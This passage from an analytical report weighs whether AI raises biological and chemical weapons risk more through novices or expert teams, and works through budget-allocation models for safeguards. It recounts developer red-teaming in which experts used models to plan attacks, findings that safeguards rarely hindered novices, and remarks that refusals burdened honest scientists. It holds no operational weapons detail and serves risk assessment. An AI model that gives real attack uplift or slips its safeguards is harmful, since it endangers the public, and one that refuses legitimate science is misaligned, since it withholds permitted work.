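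Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made and cope better with badly phrased questions, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But they compared only the quality of the models' advice, and no published laboratory trial has yet tested novices using 2026 models. The mid-2025 result is therefore a poor guide to the size of the novice channel today, and most of the reasons for doubting it suggest that the channel is now larger.

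In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio article from October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Routine handling takes days or weeks to learn, while the judgement needed to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded roughly 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international contest in biological engineering each year.

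Those students have teachers, teammates and time, so their success is better evidence that people can learn the skills than that a lone novice could learn them unaided. The trial is more directly relevant, and its results support both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected the first core task to be hard because laboratory workers traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group completed it without one. However, most people in both groups failed the later core tasks.

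The dispute over whether practical skill or judgement is the main barrier affects the expert channel too. If it is practical skill, AI would mostly help specialists, who already have that skill. If it is judgement, who benefits most depends on whether models can supply it, which developers' tests with experts examine more closely than the novice studies do.

### What developers have tested with experts

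Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Most tests with experts are red-teaming exercises, in which specialists act as attackers and see how much a model helps them. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in restricted form in April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could provide).

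The median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biology experts gave it 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4. With the model, the experts could consistently put together largely feasible catastrophe scenarios. Anthropic puts little weight on this because it believes experts could find credible routes without AI, and it judges the model mainly by the uplift ratings. Those ratings are opinions and do not measure how much more often an expert would succeed.

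Anthropic also ran a small trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no weapons expertise, wrote a plan for a demanding piece of virology. Graders checked each plan for 18 kinds of error, any of which would have caused the work to fail. The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors and did significantly better than six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan. The model working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it.

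The trials had too few participants to show small differences between models. Ten biologists who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while ten who used the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. The older model is unlikely to be better, and Anthropic warns that conditions differed between the trials. It also says that a large gap would remain between a perfect plan and a successful experiment, even for experts.

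In another exercise, ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic attack. Outside experts judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They found the results similar to those with earlier models.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting signs that models could make up for scientists' lack of specialist training. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, five small teams worked on the same scenario with the model's help. Two teams included specialists in the relevant field, and three consisted of general microbiologists with PhDs. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

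General microbiologists, like the chemist who turns to biology, fall between novice and expert, and there are many more of them than there are specialists in any one kind of weapon. If AI lets them do a specialist's work, it will add people to the expert channel, an effect observers usually expect in the novice channel. However, only nine people took part in the study, and they worked on paper.

The same tests give reason to expect that people with more training will benefit more from the model. Testers found that people who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Some testers of Mythos Preview had seen the opposite pattern, with the model helping most where the user knew least, although one of them suspected that people miss errors outside their own field. Both patterns can hold at once, because a beginner may gain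 the most knowledge and still end up with an unworkable plan, while an expert gains less but can use all of it.

In early 2024, OpenAI ran one of the few direct comparisons of how much AI helps experts and novices. It had 50 biology PhDs and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat, and gave GPT-4 to half of each group. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

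Developers' overall judgements have become less certain as models have improved. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged the model to be below CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 because the model rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak ones and gave overoptimistic plans.

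MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that the decision rests mostly on such weaknesses in exercises with human testers. Those exercises are harder to repeat for each new model than automated tests, and a weakness in judgement could disappear in the next version. The automated tests already give less reassurance. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 specialists on a test of designing biological sequences, which a biotechnology company had given to the specialists over several years.

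There is even less evidence on chemical weapons. Two experts took part in the chemical red-teaming of Mythos Preview, and their findings were similar to the biologists'.

No laboratory trial has yet tested whether AI makes experts more likely to succeed. An organiser of the novice trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that an expert trial would be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, researchers can easily score a standard task but have no obvious way to score success at something new, and research that could be turned to harm needs closer oversight. The novice trial took a team of four more than a year, and METR recommends starting pilot studies with experts now.

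### Forecasts of the risk

Forecasters can estimate risks where no experiment exists. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The survey also covered how far safeguards would bring the risk back down, which matters for dividing effort between novice-focused and expert-focused safeguards.

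AI models were close to some of those capabilities. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported a test on practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

The institute could check forecasts of this kind against the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results before seeing them.

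| Who predicted | All core tasks, internet only | All core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. Virologists were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do on their own, though the groups were too small for their ranking to be certain. These errors are still a reason for caution about the earlier survey's 1.5%, which also depends on judgements about how AI's test scores translate into harm.

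After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small fall after a very surprising result suggests that most forecasters' risk estimates depended heavily on things the trial did not measure, such as how many people would try. The forecasters also disagreed widely before learning the result, with the middle half of their first estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

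None of these forecasts separates novices from experts, and the question in the second survey also covers laboratory accidents. The closest estimate of the novice channel comes from Parry and colleagues, who asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. In that case, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose by 0.4 percentage points to 0.7%. This increase may not all come from the novice channel, because a model that gave novices so much help would probably also be better at helping experts, and the forecasters may have allowed for both.

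The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that newer models give better advice is a reason to think these figures are too low. The forecasters had also just seen an overestimate corrected, and they may have overcorrected.

### More measurement is not more risk

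Evidence on the novice channel comes from a randomised laboratory trial, a controlled study on computers, a reanalysis and a set of forecasts scored against a real outcome. Evidence on the expert channel comes from ratings, written plans and groups of around ten people, mostly in tests run by the company that sells the model. Researchers studied novices first partly for reasons unrelated to how dangerous novices are, since novices are easier to recruit and standard tasks are easier to score.

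Hersman and Nelson's warning about the focus on lone attackers therefore applies to the trials too. But the laboratory trial measured only part of one factor, the chance of success, for one group and one generation of models, so its main result alone is not enough to support the opposite conclusion, that novices pose no problem and the money should go to expert-focused safeguards.

The trials published so far don't establish whether AI adds more expected deaths through novices or through expert teams. In the invented example from the previous section, each group caused 100 expected deaths a year before AI. If the trial's estimate for a typical task, 1.42, applied directly to the chance that a novice's attack succeeds, which nobody has shown, AI would add 42 deaths a year through novices, with an interval from 26 fewer deaths to 162 more. There is no such estimate for experts. If AI made expert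 teams 1.25 times as likely to succeed, it would add 25 deaths a year, and if it doubled their chances, as Righetti assumed for biology PhDs, it would add 100.

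## Splitting the budget when probabilities can be assigned

The trials and forecasts do not settle whether AI adds more to the risk from novices or from experts. A funder who has to spend this year can still assign a probability to each answer and choose the split with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by those probabilities. The funder also has to estimate how much harm the next unit of spending would prevent in each group, which cannot be inferred from the size of each risk alone.

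### The next unit of spending

Suppose novices cause 80 of every 100 expected deaths and experts cause 20. A developer already runs good filters against novices, so another million dollars for filters would prevent only 1% of the novice deaths, or 0.8. The developer has done little about experts, so a million dollars for expert-focused safeguards would prevent 10% of the expert deaths, or 2. With these invented numbers, the next million should go to safeguards against experts, even though novices account for 80% of the risk.

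Planners protecting American infrastructure from terrorists have often set priorities by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, much as the four factors described earlier multiply to give the size of a channel. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such scores cannot show how best to allocate defensive resources. The example above illustrates one reason, which is that a score measures the size of a risk but not the cost of reducing it.

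A budget model can account for both the size of each hazard and the cost and effectiveness of measures against it. Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, built one for the state of Iowa, with 16 hazards, from tornadoes to bomb attacks, and 52 possible projects. Human disease accounts for about 98% of the expected deaths in their figures, but that alone would not justify a project against disease. The model selects the set of projects that minimizes expected loss within the budget, so a cheap, effective measure against a small hazard can displace an expensive, weak one against a large hazard.

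With two channels, the funder should keep moving money toward the one where the next dollar prevents more harm, and stop when the next dollar would prevent equal harm in both or when one channel has all the money.

### A model of two channels

The US Navy worked on a similar problem in the 1940s. A crew looking for a submarine or a downed pilot can search only a limited distance, and the target may be in either of two areas. Bernard Koopman described the Navy's solution in 1946, and *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives it step by step. Any real search is partly random, so the crew searches some ground more than once. The chance of missing a target that is in the area therefore falls exponentially with the distance searched, quickly at first and then more slowly, never reaching zero.

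Koopman's solution minimises the chance of missing the target. Replacing the two probabilities with two expected losses turns it into a model of the novice and expert channels:

loss = N·e^(−ax) + E·e^(−b(1−x))

N and E, the untreated losses, are the expected yearly harm through the novice and expert channels before the funder spends anything. The share of the budget for novice-focused safeguards is x, and a and b measure how effective the whole budget would be against each channel. If a is 3, spending everything on novice-focused safeguards leaves e^(−3), or about 5%, of the novice loss, while spending half leaves about 22%.

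The mathematics is well established, but nobody appears to have published an application of it to this choice. The version here is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

An exponential curve is a reasonable starting point if each new project removes about the same fraction of the remaining harm. Akbari and MacKenzie make that assumption, because each project in their model multiplies a hazard's probability or consequences by a number between 0 and 1. If ten equally priced projects each removed 26% of the remaining novice loss, about 5% of the original loss would be left, the same as with a = 3.

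A little more money for novice-focused safeguards prevents harm at the rate a·N·e^(−ax). For expert-focused safeguards the rate is b·E·e^(−b(1−x)). Each rate falls as its own channel gets more money, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

ln(aN) − ax = ln(bE) − b + bx

and solving for x gives the best split:

x* = [b + ln(aN/bE)] / (a + b)

If the result is below 0, novice-focused safeguards should get nothing, and if it is above 1, they should get everything. When a and b are both 3, either happens only if one untreated loss is more than about 20 times the other. At smaller ratios, the first dollar spent on the channel with the smaller untreated loss prevents more harm than the last dollar spent on the other. Koopman's solution has similar thresholds, so a search crew should ignore an area that is unlikely enough to hold the target.

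According to Engler, if a crew has divided its effort in the best way, found nothing, and then gets more time, the best use of that time leaves its total effort divided as it would have been had it known the full amount of time from the start. Under this model, a foundation could start with a small programme and add to it later without undoing its first grants, as long as its estimates of the two channels stay the same.

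### A worked example

Suppose the world is in one of two states. In state 1, AI mostly helps novices, and the untreated losses are N = 9 and E = 1. In state 2, AI mostly helps experts, who can do more damage, and the untreated losses are N = 1 and E = 16. The units are arbitrary, and a = b = 3 in both states.

A funder who knew that state 1 was true would choose x = 0.87, which would cut the total loss from 10 to 1.34. In state 2 the best split is x = 0.04, which would cut the loss from 17 to 1.79. These plans are nearly opposite, and the funder has to choose before learning which state is true.

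If the two states are equally likely, the expected untreated losses are 5 for novices and 8.5 for experts. The formula then gives a split of 0.41 and an expected loss of 2.91, about 1.45 in each channel. The best split leaves the same expected loss in each channel whenever a and b are equal and both channels get some money.

Small departures from the best split raise the expected loss only slightly. Dividing the money in half gives an expected loss of 3.01, less than 4% above the minimum. The expected loss rises to 5.42 if the whole budget goes to expert-focused safeguards and to 8.75 if it all goes to novice-focused ones.

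The calculation used only the averages of N and E, because the loss in this model is proportional to each of them. A funder who is confident about a and b therefore needs only a good estimate of each average, not a full list of possible states. These averages have to be means, but the published forecasts are mostly medians. When estimates are as spread out as the forecasters' first answers on outbreak risk, a few high values can pull the mean far above the median.

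Using means instead of medians changes the split if one channel is more uncertain than the other. Suppose the funder's median estimate is 4 for both channels. The novice loss could be 3, 4 or 5, and the expert loss could be 1, 4 or 16, with each value equally likely. The means are then 4 and 7, and the best novice share is 0.41 instead of the 0.50 suggested by the medians. Researchers have measured so little about experts that the uncertainty there is probably wider, which is a reason to spend more on experts than the medians suggest. The argument fails if most of the uncertainty is about whether expert risk is close to zero.

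The strength of spending affects the split in a less obvious way. At even odds, with a fixed at 3, the best split depends on b as follows:

| Strength of expert-focused spending (b) | Expert loss left if experts get the whole budget | Best split (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.53 |

Expert-focused safeguards get a smaller share of the budget when spending on them works very badly, because the money does more good elsewhere, and also when it works very well, because a modest sum then removes most of the loss from expert misuse. So finding that they are highly effective would not by itself be a reason to give them more of the budget.

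### If returns do not diminish

The compromise split of 0.41 depends on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that every dollar prevents as much harm as the one before, and that spending the whole budget on a channel cuts its loss by 80%. The loss is then

loss = N(1 − 0.8x) + E(1 − 0.8(1 − x))

Moving 1% of the budget from expert-focused to novice-focused safeguards prevents 0.008N more in expected novice losses and 0.008E less in expected expert losses. This trade-off is the same whatever the current split, so the whole budget should go to the channel with the larger expected loss.

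In the example, if p is the probability of state 1, the expected novice loss is 1 + 8p and the expected expert loss is 16 − 15p. They are equal when p is 15/23, or about 65%.

| Probability of state 1 | Expected novice loss | Expected expert loss | Best split, diminishing returns | Best split, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 14.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 12.3 | 0.27 | 0 |
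| 50% | 5.0 | 8.5 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 75% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.70 | 1 |

With diminishing returns, a change in the funder's probabilities shifts only part of the budget. With constant returns, a funder who moved from 64% to 66% confidence in state 1 would transfer the entire budget from experts to novices. This would hardly change the expected loss, because every split gives almost the same result near 65%. Yet two people whose estimates fell just either side of 65% would recommend opposite plans.

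The funder may also be wrong about the returns curve. At even odds, a funder who assumes constant returns spends everything on expert-focused safeguards. If returns actually diminish exponentially, the expected loss is then 5.42 instead of 2.91, an increase of 86%. If the funder makes the opposite mistake and chooses 0.41 when returns are constant, the expected loss is 7.85 instead of 6.70, an increase of 17%. With these numbers, dividing the money is the safer choice for a funder who is unsure which curve is right.

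### What is known about real curves

No published study has measured how the remaining risk in either channel changes as spending rises. The available evidence consists of a few data points and, for one safeguard, a modelled curve.

Two of the points come from the 2025 expert survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% as a baseline and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers kept the leading models proprietary and protected them against users trying to defeat their safeguards, and if major economies required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

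In this scenario AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the safeguards remove 0.85 points of it, or 89%. If the curve were exponential and the whole package used up the budget, a would be about 2.25, somewhat lower than the 3 in the example. But the two points don't determine the shape of the curve between them. Half the effort would remove about 68% of the added risk on an exponential curve and about 45% on a straight line. It might remove almost none if the measures work only once they are nearly complete.

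The survey result also combines measures inside AI models with screening, a cross-cutting safeguard, so it can't be used to estimate the strength of novice-focused spending alone. It doesn't provide a value for b either, because the scenario is about people without expertise. The figures are expert judgements about policies that nobody had fully put in place, and they assume proprietary models, which excludes the many biological tools that are already open source.

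Results from actual users look much less encouraging. In a computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, safeguards seemed rarely to hinder the novices, and the team concluded that the protections of that period hardly reduced dangerous use. If so, the value of a for those safeguards was close to zero, however much developers had spent on them.

This finding is limited because it rests on a mostly automated analysis of participants' written responses to test questions, and the study did not compare models with and without safeguards. Unlike real attackers, the participants had no reason to fear investigation. Only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections, so the study is a poor test of those protections. The laboratory trial cannot test them because it used models without the usual filters.

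In the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster put the outbreak risk at 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded in a repeat of the laboratory trial, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. These answers lie close to a straight line that would reach about 0.2% if no novice succeeded. If that pattern holds, a safeguard that halved novices' success would remove about half of the risk that depends on novices and none of the 0.2%, which includes accidents and attackers with more training. This supports multiplying the novice loss by the fraction of successes that remain, as the model does. It also suggests that no amount of novice-focused spending would bring total risk near zero.

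The most detailed curve for a real safeguard covers the screening of synthetic DNA orders. For *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the American think tank IFP, staff of Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande modelled how risk falls as more suppliers screen. Their model allows for attackers who give up beforehand, those whom a supplier refuses or reports to the police, and those who try again.

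They found that screening by a few suppliers gives almost no protection, and that going from 10% to 20% of suppliers makes no meaningful difference. The benefit rises quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen. They propose a target of 80%, but note that this is not a sharp threshold and that some risk remains even at 90%. The curve is S-shaped, flat at first and then steep, so early spending buys the least protection, whereas on an exponential curve it buys the most.

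Screening coverage also rises in large steps, since the main way to raise it is by law. The United States has about 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, the European Union 11% and China 33%. If only mandatory screening counted, laws in the United States and the EU would cover 36% of suppliers, below the steep part of the curve, and a Chinese law would raise coverage to 69%. Some suppliers already screen voluntarily, but the benefit of the first law still depends heavily on whether the other jurisdictions pass laws too.

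These results come from a model, not from observed attacks, and Sentinel Bio funds work on screening. The shape of the returns also depends on what attackers can find out. IFP cites a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. A safeguard that deters attackers through this kind of uncertainty can bring large gains early.

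Evidence on costs is better than evidence on effects, but it usually describes a whole programme. IFP reports a British estimate that mandatory screening would return £3.50 to society for every £1 spent. That is an average, and a funder needs to know what the next pound would return. That pound could return much more than £3.50 if it took coverage into the steep part of the curve, or almost nothing if coverage stayed low. Costs can also change quickly. In one study that IFP cites, checking a customer's legitimacy cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, so a budget that was too small to cover most orders might now be large enough.

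Developers could estimate part of the curve for their own safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer would do this. Testers attack the safeguards and estimate the effort needed to defeat them. A quantitative model then uses that figure to estimate how many people would be deterred and how much risk remains. A developer that repeated this for a cheap and an expensive set of safeguards, with both novice and expert testers, would have rough values for a and b.

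### Where exponential curves mislead

The exponential model assumes that the first dollar does the most good. Fixed costs can make that false, because a monitoring team or a vetting programme has to exist before it stops anyone. Suppose setting up a channel takes 20% of the budget and returns are exponential after that. At even odds, funding both channels gives an expected loss of 5.30, compared with 5.77 for funding only the expert channel. If set-up takes 25%, funding only the expert channel becomes the better plan, with an expected loss of 5.90 compared with 6.16 for funding both.

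A threshold can cause a worse error. Suppose that safeguards in either channel do nothing until they receive 60% of the budget, and then cut the loss by 80%. The exponential formula's answer of 0.41 would leave 59% for experts, just short of the threshold, so the money would prevent nothing in either channel and the expected loss would stay at 13.5. Giving experts 60% would cut it to 6.7. Security for AI model weights may behave somewhat like this, since partial security may do very little to stop well-funded thieves.

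de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, raised the general problem early on. He worked for the oil company Esso, and he noted that the exponential assumption was fairly realistic in many military searches but had definite drawbacks elsewhere. He extended Koopman's method to other curves. The condition that the next unit should do equal good in both channels still applies to them, but on an S-shaped curve it can hold at the worst split as well as at the best one. A funder facing such a curve has to compare total losses at several splits, including the two extremes.

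Some of the loss may also be impossible for any safeguard in the budget to prevent. A commercial chatbot's refusals don't affect a state programme that uses its own tools, for example. If safeguards could not reduce half of the expected expert loss of 8.5, the formula should use only the remaining 4.25. The best share for novice-focused safeguards would then rise from 0.41 to 0.53, even though experts caused most of the expected loss. The same correction could apply to novices who rely on open-source tools.

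The model further assumes that money for one channel has no effect on the other. Most real measures affect both to some degree, and attackers may change their plans in response to safeguards. The model also leaves out the burden on legitimate scientists whose requests an AI model refuses. If the biology blocks that Anthropic removed in August 2026 were stopping few attackers, they added little safety while placing a heavy burden on honest users. A funder could include that burden in the loss, which would probably reduce the share for expert-focused limits.

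## Splitting the budget when probabilities cannot be assigned

The formula for the best split needs a probability for each state of the world, and some funders will not have probabilities they trust. Akbari and MacKenzie could estimate the yearly chance of a severe winter storm in Iowa because they had counted nine in 44 years. No similar count exists for AI-assisted weapons attacks, and forecasters disagree widely about the risk of a major outbreak.

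Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing without probabilities, but these rules still require a list of possible states and an estimate of the loss under each plan in each state. Nobody appears to have published an application of them to the novice–expert split, so the calculations here are illustrations that use the invented numbers from the previous section. The untreated losses are 9 for novices and 1 for experts in state 1, and 1 for novices and 16 for experts in state 2. Spending has diminishing returns, with a = b = 3.

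Some splits can be ruled out without any probabilities. A plan is dominated if another plan does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the Northwestern University economist Manski writes that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated plan. The best share for novice-focused safeguards is 0.87 in state 1 and 0.04 in state 2, and any share above 0.87 or below 0.04 makes the loss larger in both states. Between those limits, moving money toward novice-focused safeguards always reduces the loss in state 1 and increases it in state 2. Manski says that a planner then cannot call any one choice optimal, only reasonable by some stated criterion.

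### Minimax loss and minimax regret

A cautious funder could look at the worst outcome of each split and choose the split whose worst outcome is least bad. This is the minimax loss rule. As x rises, the loss falls in state 1 and rises in state 2, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

9e^(−3x) + e^(−3(1−x)) = e^(−3x) + 16e^(−3(1−x))

Collecting terms gives 8e^(−3x) = 15e^(−3(1−x)), so x = [3 + ln(8/15)] / 6, or 0.40. The loss is then 2.91 whichever state is true.

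The regret of a split is its loss minus the lowest loss any split could achieve in the true state. That lowest loss is 1.34 in state 1 and 1.79 in state 2. Under the minimax regret rule, the funder chooses the split whose largest regret across the two states is smallest. That split is x = 0.43, where the regret is 1.35 in both states.

| Split (x) | Chosen because | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 |
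|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Best in state 2 | 8.09 | 1.79 | 6.75 | 0 |
| 0.40 | Minimax loss | 2.91 | 2.91 | 1.57 | 1.13 |
| 0.41 | Lowest expected loss at even odds | 2.79 | 3.03 | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| 0.43 | Minimax regret | 2.69 | 3.13 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.50 | Equal shares | 2.23 | 3.79 | 0.89 | 2.01 |
| 0.87 | Best in state 1 | 1.34 | 10.78 | 0 | 9.00 |

A funder who commits to one state and is wrong has a regret of 6.75 or 9.00, at least five times the maximum regret of 1.35 under the minimax regret split. The three middle rules give almost the same split, and none is far from equal shares.

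The rules agree here partly because the numbers are balanced. Suppose that state 2 also included 10 units of loss from state weapons programmes that no safeguard in the budget could prevent. The total loss would then be higher in state 2 than in state 1 at every split, so a funder using minimax loss would consider only state 2 and choose 0.04. If state 1 were true, the loss would be 8.09 instead of about 2.7. If the 10 unpreventable units were in state 1 instead, the same rule would give 0.87. The minimax regret split would stay at 0.43 in both cases, because regret subtracts the best achievable loss, which includes the same 10 units. The expected-loss split would not change either.

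Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give as a main reason to prefer regret that a planner who minimises the largest cost may give up large gains elsewhere for a tiny improvement in one disaster scenario where all the options do badly. They also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3429 under minimax cost and 0.3286 under minimax regret. This gives only mild support for regret, because the difference is about 4% and the problems look nothing like a real budget.

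There is still an argument for minimax loss. The people harmed in a catastrophe care how many of them there are, and it is no comfort to them that a planner could not have done better. A funder who thinks some total loss would be intolerable, whatever its cause, has a reason to concentrate on the state where that loss could happen, provided the funder's money can reduce it.

### When minimax regret divides money and expected loss does not

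With diminishing returns, almost any sensible rule splits the budget between channels. The rules differ much more when every dollar prevents as much harm as the one before. In that version of the example, spending the whole budget on a channel cuts its loss by 80%, and minimising expected loss means putting everything into one channel.

A funder who minimises the largest regret still divides the money. In state 1 the best plan gives everything to novice-focused safeguards, and the regret of any other split is 6.4(1 − x). In state 2 the best plan gives them nothing, and the regret is 12x. These are equal when

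x = 6.4 / (6.4 + 12) = 8/23, or about 0.35

and the largest regret is then 4.17. If the funder had to choose one channel, the better choice would be experts, with a largest regret of 6.4.

This is a case of a result that Manski published in 2009 for a planner who has two treatments, A and B, and does not know which works better. The planner knows only that the average benefit of A lies between L_A and U_A, and that of B between L_B and U_B. If the planner can give different people different treatments, minimax regret assigns B to the fraction

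(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

and A to everyone else. The numerator is the most the planner could lose by choosing A when B is better, and the other term is the most the planner could lose by choosing B when A is better. To apply it to the budget, let the dollars take the place of patients, with expert-focused safeguards as A and novice-focused ones as B. The whole budget would prevent between 0.8 and 12.8 units of harm if spent on experts and between 0.8 and 7.2 if spent on novices. The formula gives 6.4/18.4, which is 8/23 again.

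Manski argues for dividing because a planner choosing between treatments A and B can err by wrongly rejecting either one. Treating everyone with A avoids the first error completely but risks the second in full, while a mixture involves some of both and limits the size of each. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for the largest regret. If M_A is the most the planner could lose by wrongly rejecting A and M_B the most from wrongly rejecting B, a planner who can mix can limit regret to M_A·M_B / (M_A + M_B). A planner who cannot mix can only limit it to the smaller of M_A and M_B, which is always more.

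*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" may forbid a medical planner from giving similar patients different treatments. Dollars are not subject to such rules, so the result favoring a split applies to a budget at least as well as to a hospital.

At even odds, the 8/23 split has an expected loss of 7.67, compared with 6.70 for giving everything to expert-focused safeguards. If state 1 had a 90% chance, the split's expected loss would be 7.11, compared with 4.14 for giving everything to novice-focused safeguards. Whether the extra loss is worth accepting depends on how little the funder knows about the probabilities.

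### Robust decision-making

Minimax loss and minimax regret each reduce the problem to one number per plan. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed robust decision-making, which is more a procedure than a formula. Its purpose is to make better decisions rather than better predictions (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of using models and data to describe one best-estimate future. In robust decision-making, an analyst runs candidate strategies through a model under a very large number of plausible futures and looks for the conditions in which each one fails. The planners then revise the strategies to deal with those failures and test them again.

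For example, suppose the funder is unsure how effective spending is as well as which state of the world holds. The parameters a and b could each be 3, as before, or only 1, in which case spending the whole budget on that channel would remove 63% of its loss instead of 95%. Combined with the two states, this gives eight possible futures. The funder might consider a plan acceptable if it cuts the total loss by at least half, or might set a looser threshold of a third.

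| Split (x) | Futures where loss falls by half or more | Futures where loss falls by a third or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 0.43 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 0.87 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The three plans look equally good by the stricter standard, but they fail under different conditions. The splits of 0.04 and 0.87 fail whenever the funder guesses the wrong state. The split of 0.43 meets the standard in either state unless safeguards turn out to be weak in the channel that causes most of the loss.

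For a funder who plans to divide the money, then, knowing how well safeguards work may matter as much as knowing which channel is larger. A single minimax number would not have shown this. The funder could revise the plan, for example by testing the safeguards early or holding some money back until the results arrive.

A real analysis would vary many more quantities and simulate thousands of futures, and it might track several outcomes at once. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the current method as covering multiple objectives and scenarios. For safeguards, one objective could be to reduce the number of honest scientists' requests that a model refuses.

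The main weakness is that the results depend on the analyst's choice of strategies, range of futures and standard of success. In the table, changing the standard from a half to a third turns a three-way tie into a clear win for the middle split. Counting futures can also bring probabilities back in unnoticed, because "acceptable in six of eight futures" sounds like a 75% chance of success, which would be true only if the futures were equally likely. Defenders would answer that the procedure is mainly meant to find the conditions under which a plan fails, so that people who disagree about the odds can at least discuss the same weaknesses. That answer is convincing when planners revise the plan to address those weaknesses, and less so when they just pick the plan with the highest count.

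### Info-gap analysis

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a textbook on planning without agreed probabilities, covers robust decision-making and info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed. In an info-gap analysis, a planner starts with a best estimate and a requirement that the plan must meet. The planner then chooses the plan that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still meet the requirement.

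Suppose a funder estimates that, without safeguards, losses would be 5 from novices and 8.5 from experts, and requires that the total remaining loss not exceed 5. If both estimates could be too low by the same percentage, the split that tolerates the most error gives 41% of the budget to novice-focused safeguards. This split, which also minimises expected loss, meets the requirement until both losses are 72% above their estimates. If the percentage error could be three times as large for the expert estimate as for the novice estimate, the best novice share falls to 34%. That split meets the requirement until the novice loss is 38% above its estimate and the expert loss is 114% above.

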